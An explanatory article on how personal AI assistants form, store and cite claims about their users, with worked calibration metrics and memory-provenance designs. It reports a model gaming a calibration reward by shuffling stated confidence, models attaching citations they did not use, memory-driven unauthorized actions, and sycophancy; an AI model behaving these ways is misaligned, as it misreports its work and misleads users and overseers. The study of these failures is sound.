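# Calibrated and checkable confidence in personal AI assistants

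## What an assistant claims about its user, and what calibrated and checkable mean

A personal AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for one person, using information about that person. It is built around a large language model, which is software that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Apple's Siri are examples of personal AI assistants.

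A personal AI assistant makes claims about its user all the time, such as where they live, when their flight leaves, and what they like to eat. Some claims are stated in the answer. Others are implied, as when the assistant leaves steakhouses off a list of restaurants because it takes the user for a vegetarian. How far the user should rely on a claim depends partly on whether the assistant is calibrated, meaning that its confidence in its claims matches how often they turn out to be right. It also depends on whether the claim is checkable, meaning that someone can trace it to the evidence behind it and examine that evidence. Either property can exist without the other.

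### What the model gets to see

Kumari's *AI memory explained* describes new features from Apple, Google, OpenAI and Meta that draw on emails, messages, photos and calendars. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Gemini has an optional feature called Personal Intelligence, which can read Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history, and saved data from Search and Maps, according to a Google help page. Some assistants also act on what they read. Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* explains that Meta's Muse can fill out forms and send emails, so a wrong claim about a user may lead to a wrong booking.

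All this material is far too large to give to a model at once. A model can work on only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Gemini 3 has a window of one million tokens. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of how the feature works, says that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed this by orders of magnitude. So the system searches the material first. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini searches recent emails for the booking and past restaurant reservations for signs of what the user likes. It then puts the pieces that seem relevant into the window, and the model answers from those.

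The model therefore works from a selection, which Venkatachary concedes may not include all the relevant information. The search might return the email that booked a trip but miss the one that cancelled it. The selected material also isn't always in the user's own words. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads across many conversations and writes a running summary of the user, without being asked to remember anything. A later answer may rest on that summary instead of on the user's original messages.

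### Four kinds of claim

A *stated fact* is a claim that the user made explicitly to the assistant. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* gives the example of a user who mentions being lactose intolerant, after which Gemini avoids recommending milk-based products.

A *recorded fact* appears in the user's own data. Apple's announcement of its new Siri AI (2026) gives the example of a hotel confirmation number in an old email. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes Gemini getting Woodward's license plate number from a picture in his photo library.

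An *inference* is a conclusion the system draws from stated or recorded facts, and a *guess* is a claim made without specific evidence about this user. For example, an assistant is guessing if it suggests a steakhouse because most people eat meat, when the user's chats and mail contain nothing about their diet.

Woodward, a Google vice president responsible for the Gemini app, also gives an example of a bad inference drawn from a recorded fact. Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course that he loves golf, when in fact he doesn't and is there because he loves his son.

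The photos are accurate, but the inference from "is often at the course" to "loves golf" is wrong, and more photos do little to prevent the error. Evidence favors one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation, and the three-hundredth picture fits a devoted father about as well as a devoted golfer. A single photo of the man playing alone would be stronger evidence than the other three hundred. A system whose confidence grew with the number of supporting items would become very sure of something untrue. Venkatachary's longer list of known errors includes a similar case, a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user bought as a birthday present for a brother.

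The kinds are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. According to Google's help page, users must turn on two features before Gemini can personalize answers from Google Photos. One groups pictures by face, and the other estimates missing locations. So a claim that looks like a recorded fact, such as "he was at the golf course that day", may rest on software's estimate of who is in the picture and where it was taken.

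Stated facts can become outdated. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for dinner tips while in Singapore, and ChatGPT still assumes the user is there after the trip has ended. ChatGPT's newer memory system rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the date has passed. This is an improvement, but people cancel trips, so if the system relies on the date alone, it has turned a stated plan into an inference.

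An assistant can also misjudge what a user's remark shows about them. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* points out that considering learning a language is different from having mastered it. The reviewer found that Gemini mostly kept such things apart but confused some of his real interests with experiments he had run on the chatbot. Someone building an assistant has to decide which of these cases count as "the user said so". A sentence stored without the conversation around it can't show whether the user raised a topic out of interest or for work.

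### Checkable without being calibrated, and the reverse

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a predictor as calibrated if a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so a single claim cannot be calibrated, just as one rainy day cannot show that a 70% forecast was a good one. The paper distinguishes the question of when to believe an output, which is a matter of calibration, from the question of why, which requires evidence. The evidence it discusses is the training data behind a model's answer, but for a claim about a user, the evidence that matters is mostly in that user's own chats, mailbox and photo library.

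Suppose an assistant tells its user with 95% confidence that he loves golf, and links to the photos as evidence. The user opens them, sees his son in every one, and rejects the claim. The links made the claim easy to check. But if only 60% of the claims this assistant makes with 95% confidence are correct, its confidence is badly calibrated, and a user who doesn't open the photos will be misled.

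Suppose an assistant has no information about what its individual users eat and gives each of them a 90% chance of eating meat. If nine in ten of them do, its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But a user has no evidence to inspect, because the estimate isn't based on anything about them, and a vegetarian gets the same 90% as everyone else.

### One worked case for the measures

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the standard measures all need a confidence score for each claim and a judgment of whether the claim was correct. Suppose an assistant makes twenty claims and someone finds out which were right. It gives ten claims a confidence of 90%, and seven of them are right. It gives the other ten 60%, and six are right.

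**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts claims into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the claims. The 90% bin is off by 0.20 and the 60% bin is exact:

ECE = (10/20) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (10/20) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

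Brier = [7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 3 × (0.9 − 0)² + 6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 4 × (0.6 − 0)²] / 20 = 4.90 / 20 = 0.245

The three wrong claims at 90% contribute 2.43 of that 4.90, about half the total. Squaring makes confident errors expensive.

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures *discrimination*, or how well confidence separates right claims from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong claim are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation. The 13 right claims and 7 wrong ones here make 91 pairs. The right claim has the higher confidence in 28 pairs and the lower in 18, and the other 45 are ties, which count half. That gives 50.5/91, or about 0.55, so this assistant's confidence is almost no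 help in deciding which of its claims to doubt.

By comparison, an assistant that attaches 65% confidence to each of the 20 claims has an ECE of zero, because 13 of them are right. Its Brier score is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, better than 0.245, but its confidence doesn't separate the right claims from the wrong ones. The table adds two more assistants, which also get 13 claims right each.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
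|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (7 of 10 right) and 60% (6 of 10 right) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% for all twenty | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 70% (7 of 10 right) and 60% (6 of 10 right) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 90% (9 of 10 right) and 40% (4 of 10 right) | 0 | 0.165 | 0.77 |

It may seem odd that a constant beats an assistant that at least tries to tell its claims apart. The algebra in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows why. If a bin has stated confidence *p* and true accuracy *q*, its expected squared error is

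q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the price of stating the wrong number. It vanishes only when *p* equals *q*, which is why honest figures minimize the Brier score. Averaging over the bins and rearranging gives

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average of (p − q)², so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. For the first assistant, these are 0.02, 0.0025 and 0.2275, and 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245, as before.

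The uncertainty term is the score someone would get by always giving the average. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats it as the benchmark because a useful forecast has to gain more from resolution than it loses to reliability. The first assistant gains 0.0025 and loses 0.02. Relabeling its 90% claims as 70%, as in the third row, removes the loss and brings its score just under the benchmark. AUROC does not change because the claims stay in the same order. Getting to the fourth row requires better information about which claims are doubtful, which relabeling cannot supply.

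Training a model for calibration can push it toward the constant answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems with a reward for well-calibrated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had learned to shift its stated confidence among a few frequently used values so that the average matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. *CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together because a model can be calibrated on average and still fail to distinguish its successes from its failures.

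ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, a weakness that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress. If eight of the 60% claims had been right instead of six, confidence and accuracy would differ by 0.20 in each of the two bins, and the ECE would be 0.20. With all twenty claims in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would be zero. ECE is also unreliable on small samples. An assistant whose 90% claims are right 90% of the time in the long run would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time, so twenty claims can illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to judge a product.

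### Who can tell whether a personal claim is right

The worked case assumed that someone finds out which claims were right. That is easy in mathematics, where Wang and colleagues used an automated checker that had the correct answers. There is no list of correct answers for checking a claim about a user, such as "he loves golf".

Outsiders are poorly placed to check an assistant's claims about its user. Google employs human reviewers who assess, among other things, whether Gemini's responses were inaccurate. But Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside service providers. This is a sensible protection, but it means that a reviewer who reads a confident claim that a user enjoys golf cannot ask him whether it is true. The reviewer can catch a claim that contradicts the conversation, but will usually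 miss one that is plausible but false.

That leaves the user, who can check the claim only by remembering or by opening the source. Which one works depends on the claim. He knows how he feels about golf without consulting a document, and no document could prove him wrong. He may remember the date of a hotel booking from three years ago less accurately than the assistant does, so he has to check the email. If the claim is an inference, opening the source confirms only the evidence behind it. He can see that the photos show a golf course, but he still has to supply the reason he was there.

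Sometimes a user can't check a claim from memory or by looking at its sources. People forget casual remarks, and an assistant may have based a claim on one from a chat long ago. OpenAI says that the sources ChatGPT displays may not include every factor behind a response. Google warns that when a user deletes an email or a photo, Gemini may take days to reflect the change, so it can keep making a claim after the evidence has been deleted.

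Calibration is especially hard to measure for personal claims because it can only be judged over many claims. The company that runs the assistant sees many but does not know which are true. Each user knows, or can find out, the truth about a few dozen at most, which is too few to reliably distinguish an assistant that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time. Developers rarely publish calibration results even where answer keys exist. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

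## Recording what the user said apart from what the system inferred

A user who wants to know why an assistant thinks he loves golf needs to know whether he told it so or it inferred this from his photos. The assistant keeps or loses that information when it turns a conversation or an email into a memory entry, a short text it can use in later conversations.

### From a message to a memory entry

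The first step is extraction, in which a language model reads a conversation and picks out what to keep. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) gives the example of Mem0, a memory system that stores standalone statements such as "User is vegetarian and dairy-free". The system can use that statement in a later conversation without the original chat, but the wording is the same whether the user said it or the model inferred it from three requests for dairy-free recipes.

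The model also rewrites what it extracts. *H-Mem* (2026) tells it to split text aggressively into entries of one claim each, which makes them easy to search but can separate a claim from its qualification. Someone who says "I'm vegetarian, except at my parents' house" may be recorded as vegetarian, without the exception. *MemReader* (2026) asks for whatever the user "would plausibly remember", written in the third person, so "I felt exhausted" becomes "The user felt exhausted". This turns the user's testimony into an assertion by the system, which looks just like the system's other assertions about the user.

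Systems may also reword the dates a user gives. *CreaMem* (2026) has the model convert phrases such as "last weekend" into calendar dates. In its example, a message of 6 July 2023 mentions a camping trip last weekend and a sunset that the user painted last year. The trip falls on 1–2 July, but the painting could date from any time in 2022, and both entries also inherit the timestamp of the conversation. In *Jev-Mem* (2026), the timestamp marks when the system observed a statement, not necessarily when the event occurred. A system that treated the conversation's timestamp as the date of the event would date the painting at least six months too late.

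The next step is consolidation, which merges material from the user, the assistant and outside tools into one set of memories. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how often this step loses the source of a claim. They built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, and in the other it comes from another source, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never confirms it. Seven language models then wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

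In 48 of the 49 combinations, the models gave some unconfirmed claims more authority than the source did. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it kept none of those claims. On average, the models dropped 74.0% of the unconfirmed claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact, and kept 17.8% without them, so they overstated the authority of about two-thirds of the claims they kept. When the researchers marked the claim as one to keep, the models overstated it in 55.8% of cases. Adding an instruction to preserve who said it, how certain they were, and whether the user had endorsed it reduced the rate to 9.9%.

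The same study also shows that recording a memory's source in a separate label works better than mentioning it in the memory's text. Models received a memory and a task that depended on it. With the source removed, they took an unauthorized action in 50.3% of cases. Mentioning the source in the text lowered this only to 40.5%, while attaching a separate, correct label lowered it to 5.8%. In a test of the whole process, where a model assigned the labels automatically, the labels reduced unauthorized actions from 16.9% to zero, with almost no change in the number of legitimate tasks completed.

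This labeling scheme would need changes before a personal assistant could use it. The scheme treats everything from a tool as unendorsed, but a hotel's email is usually better evidence of a booking than the user's memory. It also assigns labels by speaker, so a wrong conclusion that the model draws from the user's message gets the user's authority. An entry therefore needs to show who supplied the evidence and whether the claim goes beyond it.

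The last step is updating the memories when new information arrives. In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a correct set of memories and a new conversation from a simulated user, and asked which entries to delete or add. Depending on the model, between 62.6% and 98.5% of deletions were wrong, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 79.0%. A wrong deletion can remove what the user said and leave behind a conclusion drawn from it, which nobody can then trace to its source. Marking an old entry as superseded is safer, because the system can reverse it.

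### How closely ChatGPT's memories follow users' words

These experiments used artificial conversations, but Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied real ones in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. Eighty ChatGPT users, recruited through Prolific, donated their data for research after requesting it under the GDPR, the European Union law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 1,058 conversations with 65 of the users. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT saved the rest unprompted, although a search for set phrases will miss requests worded differently.

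The study used three measures of whether a memory was grounded in what the user had written:

- **Word overlap** is the share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's text. It averaged 47% against the message that triggered the memory, 63% against the user's messages in that conversation so far, and 84% against the fullest version of the user's history.
- **Semantic similarity** compares numerical representations of the meaning of two texts, so that a paraphrase can score well. It was at least 0.51 in every comparison, which is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated texts would score.
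- **A model's judgment** came from GPT-4o, which rated each memory from 1 (unsupported or contradicted) to 5 (directly stated). Against the full history, it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 memories and agreed with it about 94% of the time.

By the paper's own definition, its headline figure of 84% is the average share of a memory's words that are directly grounded in what the user wrote, though the paper presents it as the share of memories that are. If a user wrote "my brother loves heavy metal" and the system stored "User loves heavy metal", three of the four words would match, but the memory would still be wrong. The full history also includes memories that ChatGPT wrote earlier, so one mistaken memory can count as support for the next.

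GPT-4o's ratings are closer to what a developer needs to know. It rated 23% of the memories, or roughly 470, below the level of a paraphrase. Some of these are false alarms. One memory gave the name of a user who had asked for a cover letter and uploaded a file. GPT-4o rated the name as unsupported because it could not see the file, which is probably where the name came from. Other memories did go beyond what the user said. A user who wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" got the memory "User likes Nirvana." Another asked for cheap meals that would give more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet.

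Both conclusions are plausible, and the second is probably right, but they are worded just like the things users said. This matters more because 52% of the memories described a mental state, most often a desire, which only the user can confirm. The ratings also don't show whether any memory was true, since GPT-4o compared each one with the user's text and nobody asked the users.

### Google's known errors and the fields that would catch them

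Venkatachary lists errors that Google has found in Personal Intelligence. Most of them would be easier to catch if each memory entry had five fields besides its text:

- the **source**, meaning the message or document it came from
- the **subject**, meaning the person it is about
- the **date** of the event, separate from the date of recording
- the **status**, such as planned, ordered, completed, ended or superseded
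- the **type of claim**: stated fact, recorded fact, inference or guess

| Known error | Google's example | Field that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Relying too much on one interest | Planning a trip to Australia around coffee shops | Type of claim, but only in part |
| Taking another person's tastes for the user's | Suggesting metal concerts after the user bought tickets for a brother | Subject |
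| Mixing up dates | Treating an upcoming application deadline as past | Date |
| Misreading a relationship | Taking a mother for a grandmother because of an ambiguous email | Type of claim, together with source |
| Missing a life change | Suggesting an anniversary dinner with a former partner | Status |
| Taking a purchase for a completed act | Recommending a sequel to someone who returned the first book | Status |
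| Overlooking a correction | Suggesting a steakhouse a week after the user said "I don't usually eat steak" | Source and status |

The coffee shop example fits least well. The user may really love coffee shops, in which case every field could be correct and the itinerary would still be bad. The mistake is in how the assistant used the claim. Marking the claim as an inference might lead the assistant to rely on it less, but wouldn't indicate that a trip to Australia should include other things too.

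Life changes are also difficult because a status field can only reflect what the system has found out, and a divorce may leave no email that announces it. The entry can still record the date of the last evidence. If the latest sign of a marriage is four years old, the assistant has a reason to be careful about suggesting an anniversary dinner.

When a user corrects the system, the source field shows that the correction came directly from the user, and the status field marks the old entry as retired. Neither field helps if the correction was never recorded, or if the system doesn't retrieve it when picking restaurants.

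Several research systems already use fields like these. *H-Mem* requires every entry to point to the fragments of conversation it came from. *Eywa* (2026) stores lasting facts about a person separately from observed events, so it can record "went to a concert in May" without inferring "goes to concerts". *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) labels each claim as direct, reported, assumption, intent or advice. The intent label would apply when a user mentions a trip he hasn't taken yet.

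### Two rules for the model that writes the entries

The reliability of these fields depends on the model that fills them in, so the model needs rules for borderline cases. *PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides three tests for separating an explicit event from a tentative guess. Its memory system applies them when a message is new but doesn't clearly contradict what it has already stored.

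1. **Authorship.** Did the user say this in words, or is the model reading between the lines?
2. **Abstraction.** Is it a concrete action, an object or a feeling the user reported, or is it a personality trait, a hidden goal or an underlying cause?
3. **Ambiguity.** Would ten people who saw the message all agree on the fact?

The authorship test handles "Give me bands like Nirvana" well, because the user wrote the request but the model inferred that he likes Nirvana. The ambiguity test is less clear-cut here, because ten readers might well agree that he does. The prompt has no rule for cases where the tests disagree. The ten readers are also imaginary, so the model is estimating how obvious its own reading would seem to others.

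After choosing a category, the model gives the entry a confidence score. Explicit events get between 0.60 and 0.70, and inferences between 0.50 and 0.59. Within these bands the prompt sets further values, such as 0.65 for an ordinary statement and 0.50 for a highly speculative guess. The system then combines the model's number with a figure based on how surprising the message is:

starting score = ½ × [low + σ(x) × (high − low)] + ½ × q

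Here *low* and *high* are the ends of the band, *q* is the model's number, *x* is the surprise score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises with *x*. At this stage *x* lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so explicit events start at about 0.63 to 0.68 and inferences at about 0.52 to 0.57.

These numbers make little sense as probabilities. If a user says he bought a car, there is far more than a 65% chance that he did, but a highly speculative reading of someone's personality should often get much less than 50%. The formula also gives a slightly higher score to a more surprising message, although a claim that fits badly with what else is known about a person would normally deserve more doubt.

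Zhong and colleagues call the score an "operational support score" and use it mainly to decide which memories to retrieve. Retrieval can work well with scores that aren't probabilities. PreCoMem's overall accuracy on LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations, was 85.1% with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, about one point above the next-best system. But if a developer used these bands to tell users the system was "65% confident", that number would come from a prompt rather than from a count of how many such claims were true.

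A further problem is that repeated evidence can get an inference recorded as a fact. Each time a message supports an entry, the system closes part of the gap between the entry's score and 1. The suggested amount in the prompt is 40% to 70% for an ordinary repetition. At 50%, an inference that starts at 0.55 rises to 0.775 and then to about 0.89. At 0.80 the system permanently relabels it as a fact. If a father kept mentioning his afternoons at the golf course, two repetitions could turn "loves golf" from a hypothesis into a fact.

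"Fact" in PreCoMem therefore means a claim with a lot of support, whether or not the user stated it. The entries link to the original messages, so a developer can still look up what the user said. The model that writes the answer receives the text of the memories, ordered by support, and some excerpts from past conversations, but not the scores or labels. A better design would store the type of claim and the amount of support in separate fields and pass both to that model.

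The second rule, from DyadMem's extraction instructions, is that the model should not infer a current status. One of the benchmark's sample entries records that on 19 February 2026 the user came back from a call feeling more sure of themself, without adding that the user is now a confident person. In the earlier Singapore example, the rule would keep "planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" after July had passed, until evidence showed that the user went.

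If followed strictly, the rule would leave an assistant with little to say about the present, because people mention once that they live in Leeds and don't repeat it every month. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* takes the opposite default, treating a claim as current unless there is evidence that it is historical or uncertain. That suits an address but not a hotel stay, and it would leave a user recorded as married after a divorce the assistant hasn't heard about. It seems better to store the dated statement as it is and, when a question comes up, decide whether it still holds. The assistant can then consider how old the statement is and how long such things usually last, and treat the answer as an inference.

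### A concert receipt, from email to entry

Suppose a ticket seller emails a user on 3 March 2026 to confirm an order for two seats at a heavy metal concert on 16 May. A poorly designed system might first record, correctly, that the user bought two tickets. It might then rewrite this as "User is going to a heavy metal concert", which adds a claim about attendance. After merging that with other entries about music, it might keep only "User enjoys heavy metal", which adds a claim about taste and drops the record of the purchase.

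A careful system would store the order as a recorded fact, and if it stored the taste at all, it would do so in a separate entry marked as an inference. Suppose that on 10 March the user mentions in a chat that the tickets are a birthday present for his brother. The three entries would then look like this:

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Ordered two tickets to a heavy metal concert | The tickets are a birthday present | Likes heavy metal |
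| Type of claim | Recorded fact | Stated fact | Inference |
| Subject | The user, as buyer | The user's brother, as recipient | The user |
| Source | Seller's email, 3 March | User's chat message, 10 March | Entry 1 |
| Date | Order 3 March, concert 16 May | Date of birthday unknown | None |
| Status | Ordered, attendance unknown | Current on 10 March | Withdrawn on 10 March because of entry 2 |

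Entry 3 lists entry 1 as its source, so when the chat message explains the purchase, the system can find the conclusion it drew from that purchase. Withdrawing entry 3 is better than deleting it, because the emailed receipt is still in the mailbox. A system with no record of the rejected inference could read the receipt again next month and draw the same conclusion.

The user hasn't said that his brother likes heavy metal, so adding that would be another inference. There are two seats, so the user may be going too. After 16 May the first entry should still have the status "ordered", because neither the email nor the chat message shows that anyone went.

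## Showing the user which sources an answer drew on

The three concert entries link to their sources, but the links help the user only if the assistant shows him the source when it uses an entry. Suppose that in June it recommends a heavy metal festival. He needs to see that the suggestion is based on a ticket receipt, open the receipt, and tell the assistant that it drew the wrong conclusion.

### What ChatGPT and Google's assistants display

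OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT feature called Sources in May 2026, together with a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant. According to VentureBeat, users tap a button at the bottom of a response to see which files or past chats ChatGPT used. OpenAI says the list can also include saved memories, connected emails, and custom instructions (standing directions the user has written). Depending on the source, the user can open it, correct it, delete it, or mark it as not relevant.

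The list covers the whole response, so if ChatGPT suggests a festival, a hotel and a train, and lists two emails and a chat, the user has to work out which source goes with which suggestion. OpenAI acknowledges that the list may be incomplete, and VentureBeat warns companies that it could conflict with their own logs of what the system retrieved. A retrieval log can differ from a model's account of what it used, because the log includes items that entered the context window but didn't affect the answer, and the account may omit items that did. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page how ChatGPT compiles the list.

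ChatGPT's memory summary outlines what ChatGPT may use in any conversation. The user can type a correction or highlight a passage to correct. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually.

Correcting a claim in one place may not be enough, because ChatGPT can store the same information in several places. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but doesn't delete the original source. To remove something completely, the user has to delete the memory, the chat, and any other copies in files or connected apps.

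Google promises less about individual answers. Its *Personal Intelligence* page says that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used from connected sources, and that users can ask for more information if it doesn't. But Gemini generates that requested explanation after the answer, so it may name a plausible source instead of the one it used.

Google's AI Mode, which answers search questions with a language model, ties sources more closely to the text. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that icons for Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search appear beside the passages that draw on them. Glenn Gabe, a search consultant who documented the icons in January 2026, said users could tap them for citations and click through to the information or photos. PPC Land is inconsistent about how precise the icons are. It says they lead to the specific item, but also suggests that a future version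 might identify specific emails instead of only the app.

Gemini also has a Memory summary, which users correct by telling Gemini what is wrong. When TechRadar tried it, Gemini asked follow-up questions if a request was unclear. A separate Memory history shows when Gemini added or changed information, which could help a user work out which conversation an error came from.

| Display | What the source attaches to | What the user can do | Known gap |
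|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Sources | The whole response | Open it, correct or delete some kinds, mark it as not relevant | May not show every factor |
| ChatGPT's memory summary | No particular response | Correct the text or ask ChatGPT not to mention something | Omits some details and sources |
| References in Gemini | Wherever Gemini mentions them | Ask for more information | Gemini may not give them |
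| Icons in AI Mode | A passage | Tap through to the source | Unclear whether every icon leads to a specific item |
| Gemini's Memory summary and history | No particular response | Correct the text and see when it changed | Corrections leave the original chats in place |

An assistant can also keep sources without displaying them. Thomas, a technology journalist, describes an analysis of Muse's files by the developer Peter James. In the installation James examined, Muse checked new information against the original messages and stored references to them. A source display would need these references, but their presence doesn't establish what Meta shows users.

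### Does the source exist, support the claim, and shape the answer?

The easiest of these questions to test is whether the source exists. A program can check that the cited email is in the user's mailbox. This catches invented citations and emails the user has since deleted, but it doesn't check what the email contains.

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires comparing the two. *ProvenAI* (2026), a system for tracing the evidence in generated answers, automates part of this by comparing the titles of the cited documents with a list of documents known to support the correct answer. No such list exists for a user's mailbox, so a person or another model would have to check the claim against the email itself.

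Another approach is to ask the question again using only the cited text. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tried this on five sets of 500 questions about documents. They asked models to name the sentences that contributed to an answer. Those sentences alone produced the same answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but the results show why developers should test a model's list of sources before accepting it.

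Their own system, BLIP, searches for a passage that passes the test and contains nothing unnecessary. It first discards blocks of text that seem unrelated to the question and answer, checking that the model still gives an equivalent answer. It then removes sentences until removing any remaining one would change the answer. Without the first step, removing sentences one at a time took more than two hours on documents averaging 9,000 tokens and cost over 100 times as much as the original answer. BLIP costs about as much as the original answer.

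The test shows that the model reaches the same answer from the passage, not that the answer follows from it. This weakness matters a lot for personal claims. An assistant that reads a whole mailbox and concludes that the user likes heavy metal may well reach the same conclusion from a ticket receipt alone, so the receipt passes even if the tickets were a present. Lin and colleagues accept this limit, noting that if the original answer is wrong, no passage can be its correct provenance.

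They also warn that if a model averages the numbers 1 to 5, the single number 3 reproduces the answer, even though the model used all five. Similarly, one £40 receipt might reproduce the claim that a user usually spends £40 on dinner, but it can't show what he usually spends. A claim that something is absent, such as "You have nothing booked on Friday", has no single entry to cite because it depends on the assistant having searched the whole calendar.

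The third question, whether the source shaped the answer, calls for a removal test. The tester takes the source out of the context, regenerates the answer, and sees what changes. *ProvenAI* counts a source as influential if removing it changes either the answer or its citations. Because a model may word its answer differently each time, or choose a different suggestion, it is better to generate several answers with and without the source:

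influence = share of answers containing the claim with the source − share without it

Suppose the assistant recommends metal concerts in 18 of 20 answers with the receipt available and in 2 of 20 without it. The receipt's influence is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so it accounts for most of those recommendations.

A result near zero is harder to interpret. If a hotel booking appears in both an email and the calendar, removing either one changes nothing, because the model can use the other. The tester has to remove both, along with any memories derived from them. If he removes a receipt but leaves the entry "Likes heavy metal" that came from it, the recommendations will continue and the receipt will seem to have had no influence. This is another reason to record which entries came from which source.

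The three tests can give different results for the same citation:

| Answer and citation | Exists? | Supports the claim? | Shaped the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel confirmation number, read from the email it cites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same number, taken from a saved memory, with the email added afterwards | Yes | Yes | No |
| "You like heavy metal", inferred from the receipt it cites | Yes | No | Yes |

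A source list handles the last row worst. A user who glances at the list will see a ticket seller's name next to a claim about his taste in music, with no sign that the assistant inferred the claim from that source. The assistant could make this clear by displaying the entry's type of claim.

### Citations added after the answer

The middle row describes post-rationalization, in which a model writes an answer first and then attaches a source that seems to fit. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia, meaning that the model hadn't used the source it cited. The paper also compared an ordinary model with three search agents built by training that model further with rewards for correct answers. The agents added citations after the fact about as often as the original model,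 and one did so slightly more often.

That result makes sense, since a model rewarded for the right answer gets the same reward whether or not it used the source it cites. The one-in-seven figure may not apply to personal assistants, though. A model can know the content of Wikipedia from its training, but it has normally never seen a user's hotel booking. It is more likely to take the booking from a saved memory or a summary and then cite a matching email.

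A removal test can reveal some of these cases, but it examines only the model's inputs and outputs. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that these alone cannot establish whether a citation is faithful. Its method, activation patching, replaces some of the model's internal values during a run with values from another run and checks whether the citations change. This identifies parts of the model that influence citation, which the researchers could use to produce missing citations. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator testing ChatGPT or Gemini would have to rely on removal tests, which are possible only if the product lets the evaluator control what it retrieves.

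A citation added after the answer is written can still help the user check it. If the hotel's email contains the right number, he can confirm it there regardless of where the model got it. But to correct an error, he needs to know which source produced it. If the hotel changes the booking and he deletes the old email, the assistant may keep giving the old number because it got it from a memory that it never listed.

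### Stored preferences that change answers unannounced

A source list can also omit something that shaped the answer. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemSyco-Bench* that most tests of memory systems check whether the systems store, retrieve and update memories correctly, but not how those memories affect the model's reasoning. They focus on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when doing so makes its answer less accurate.

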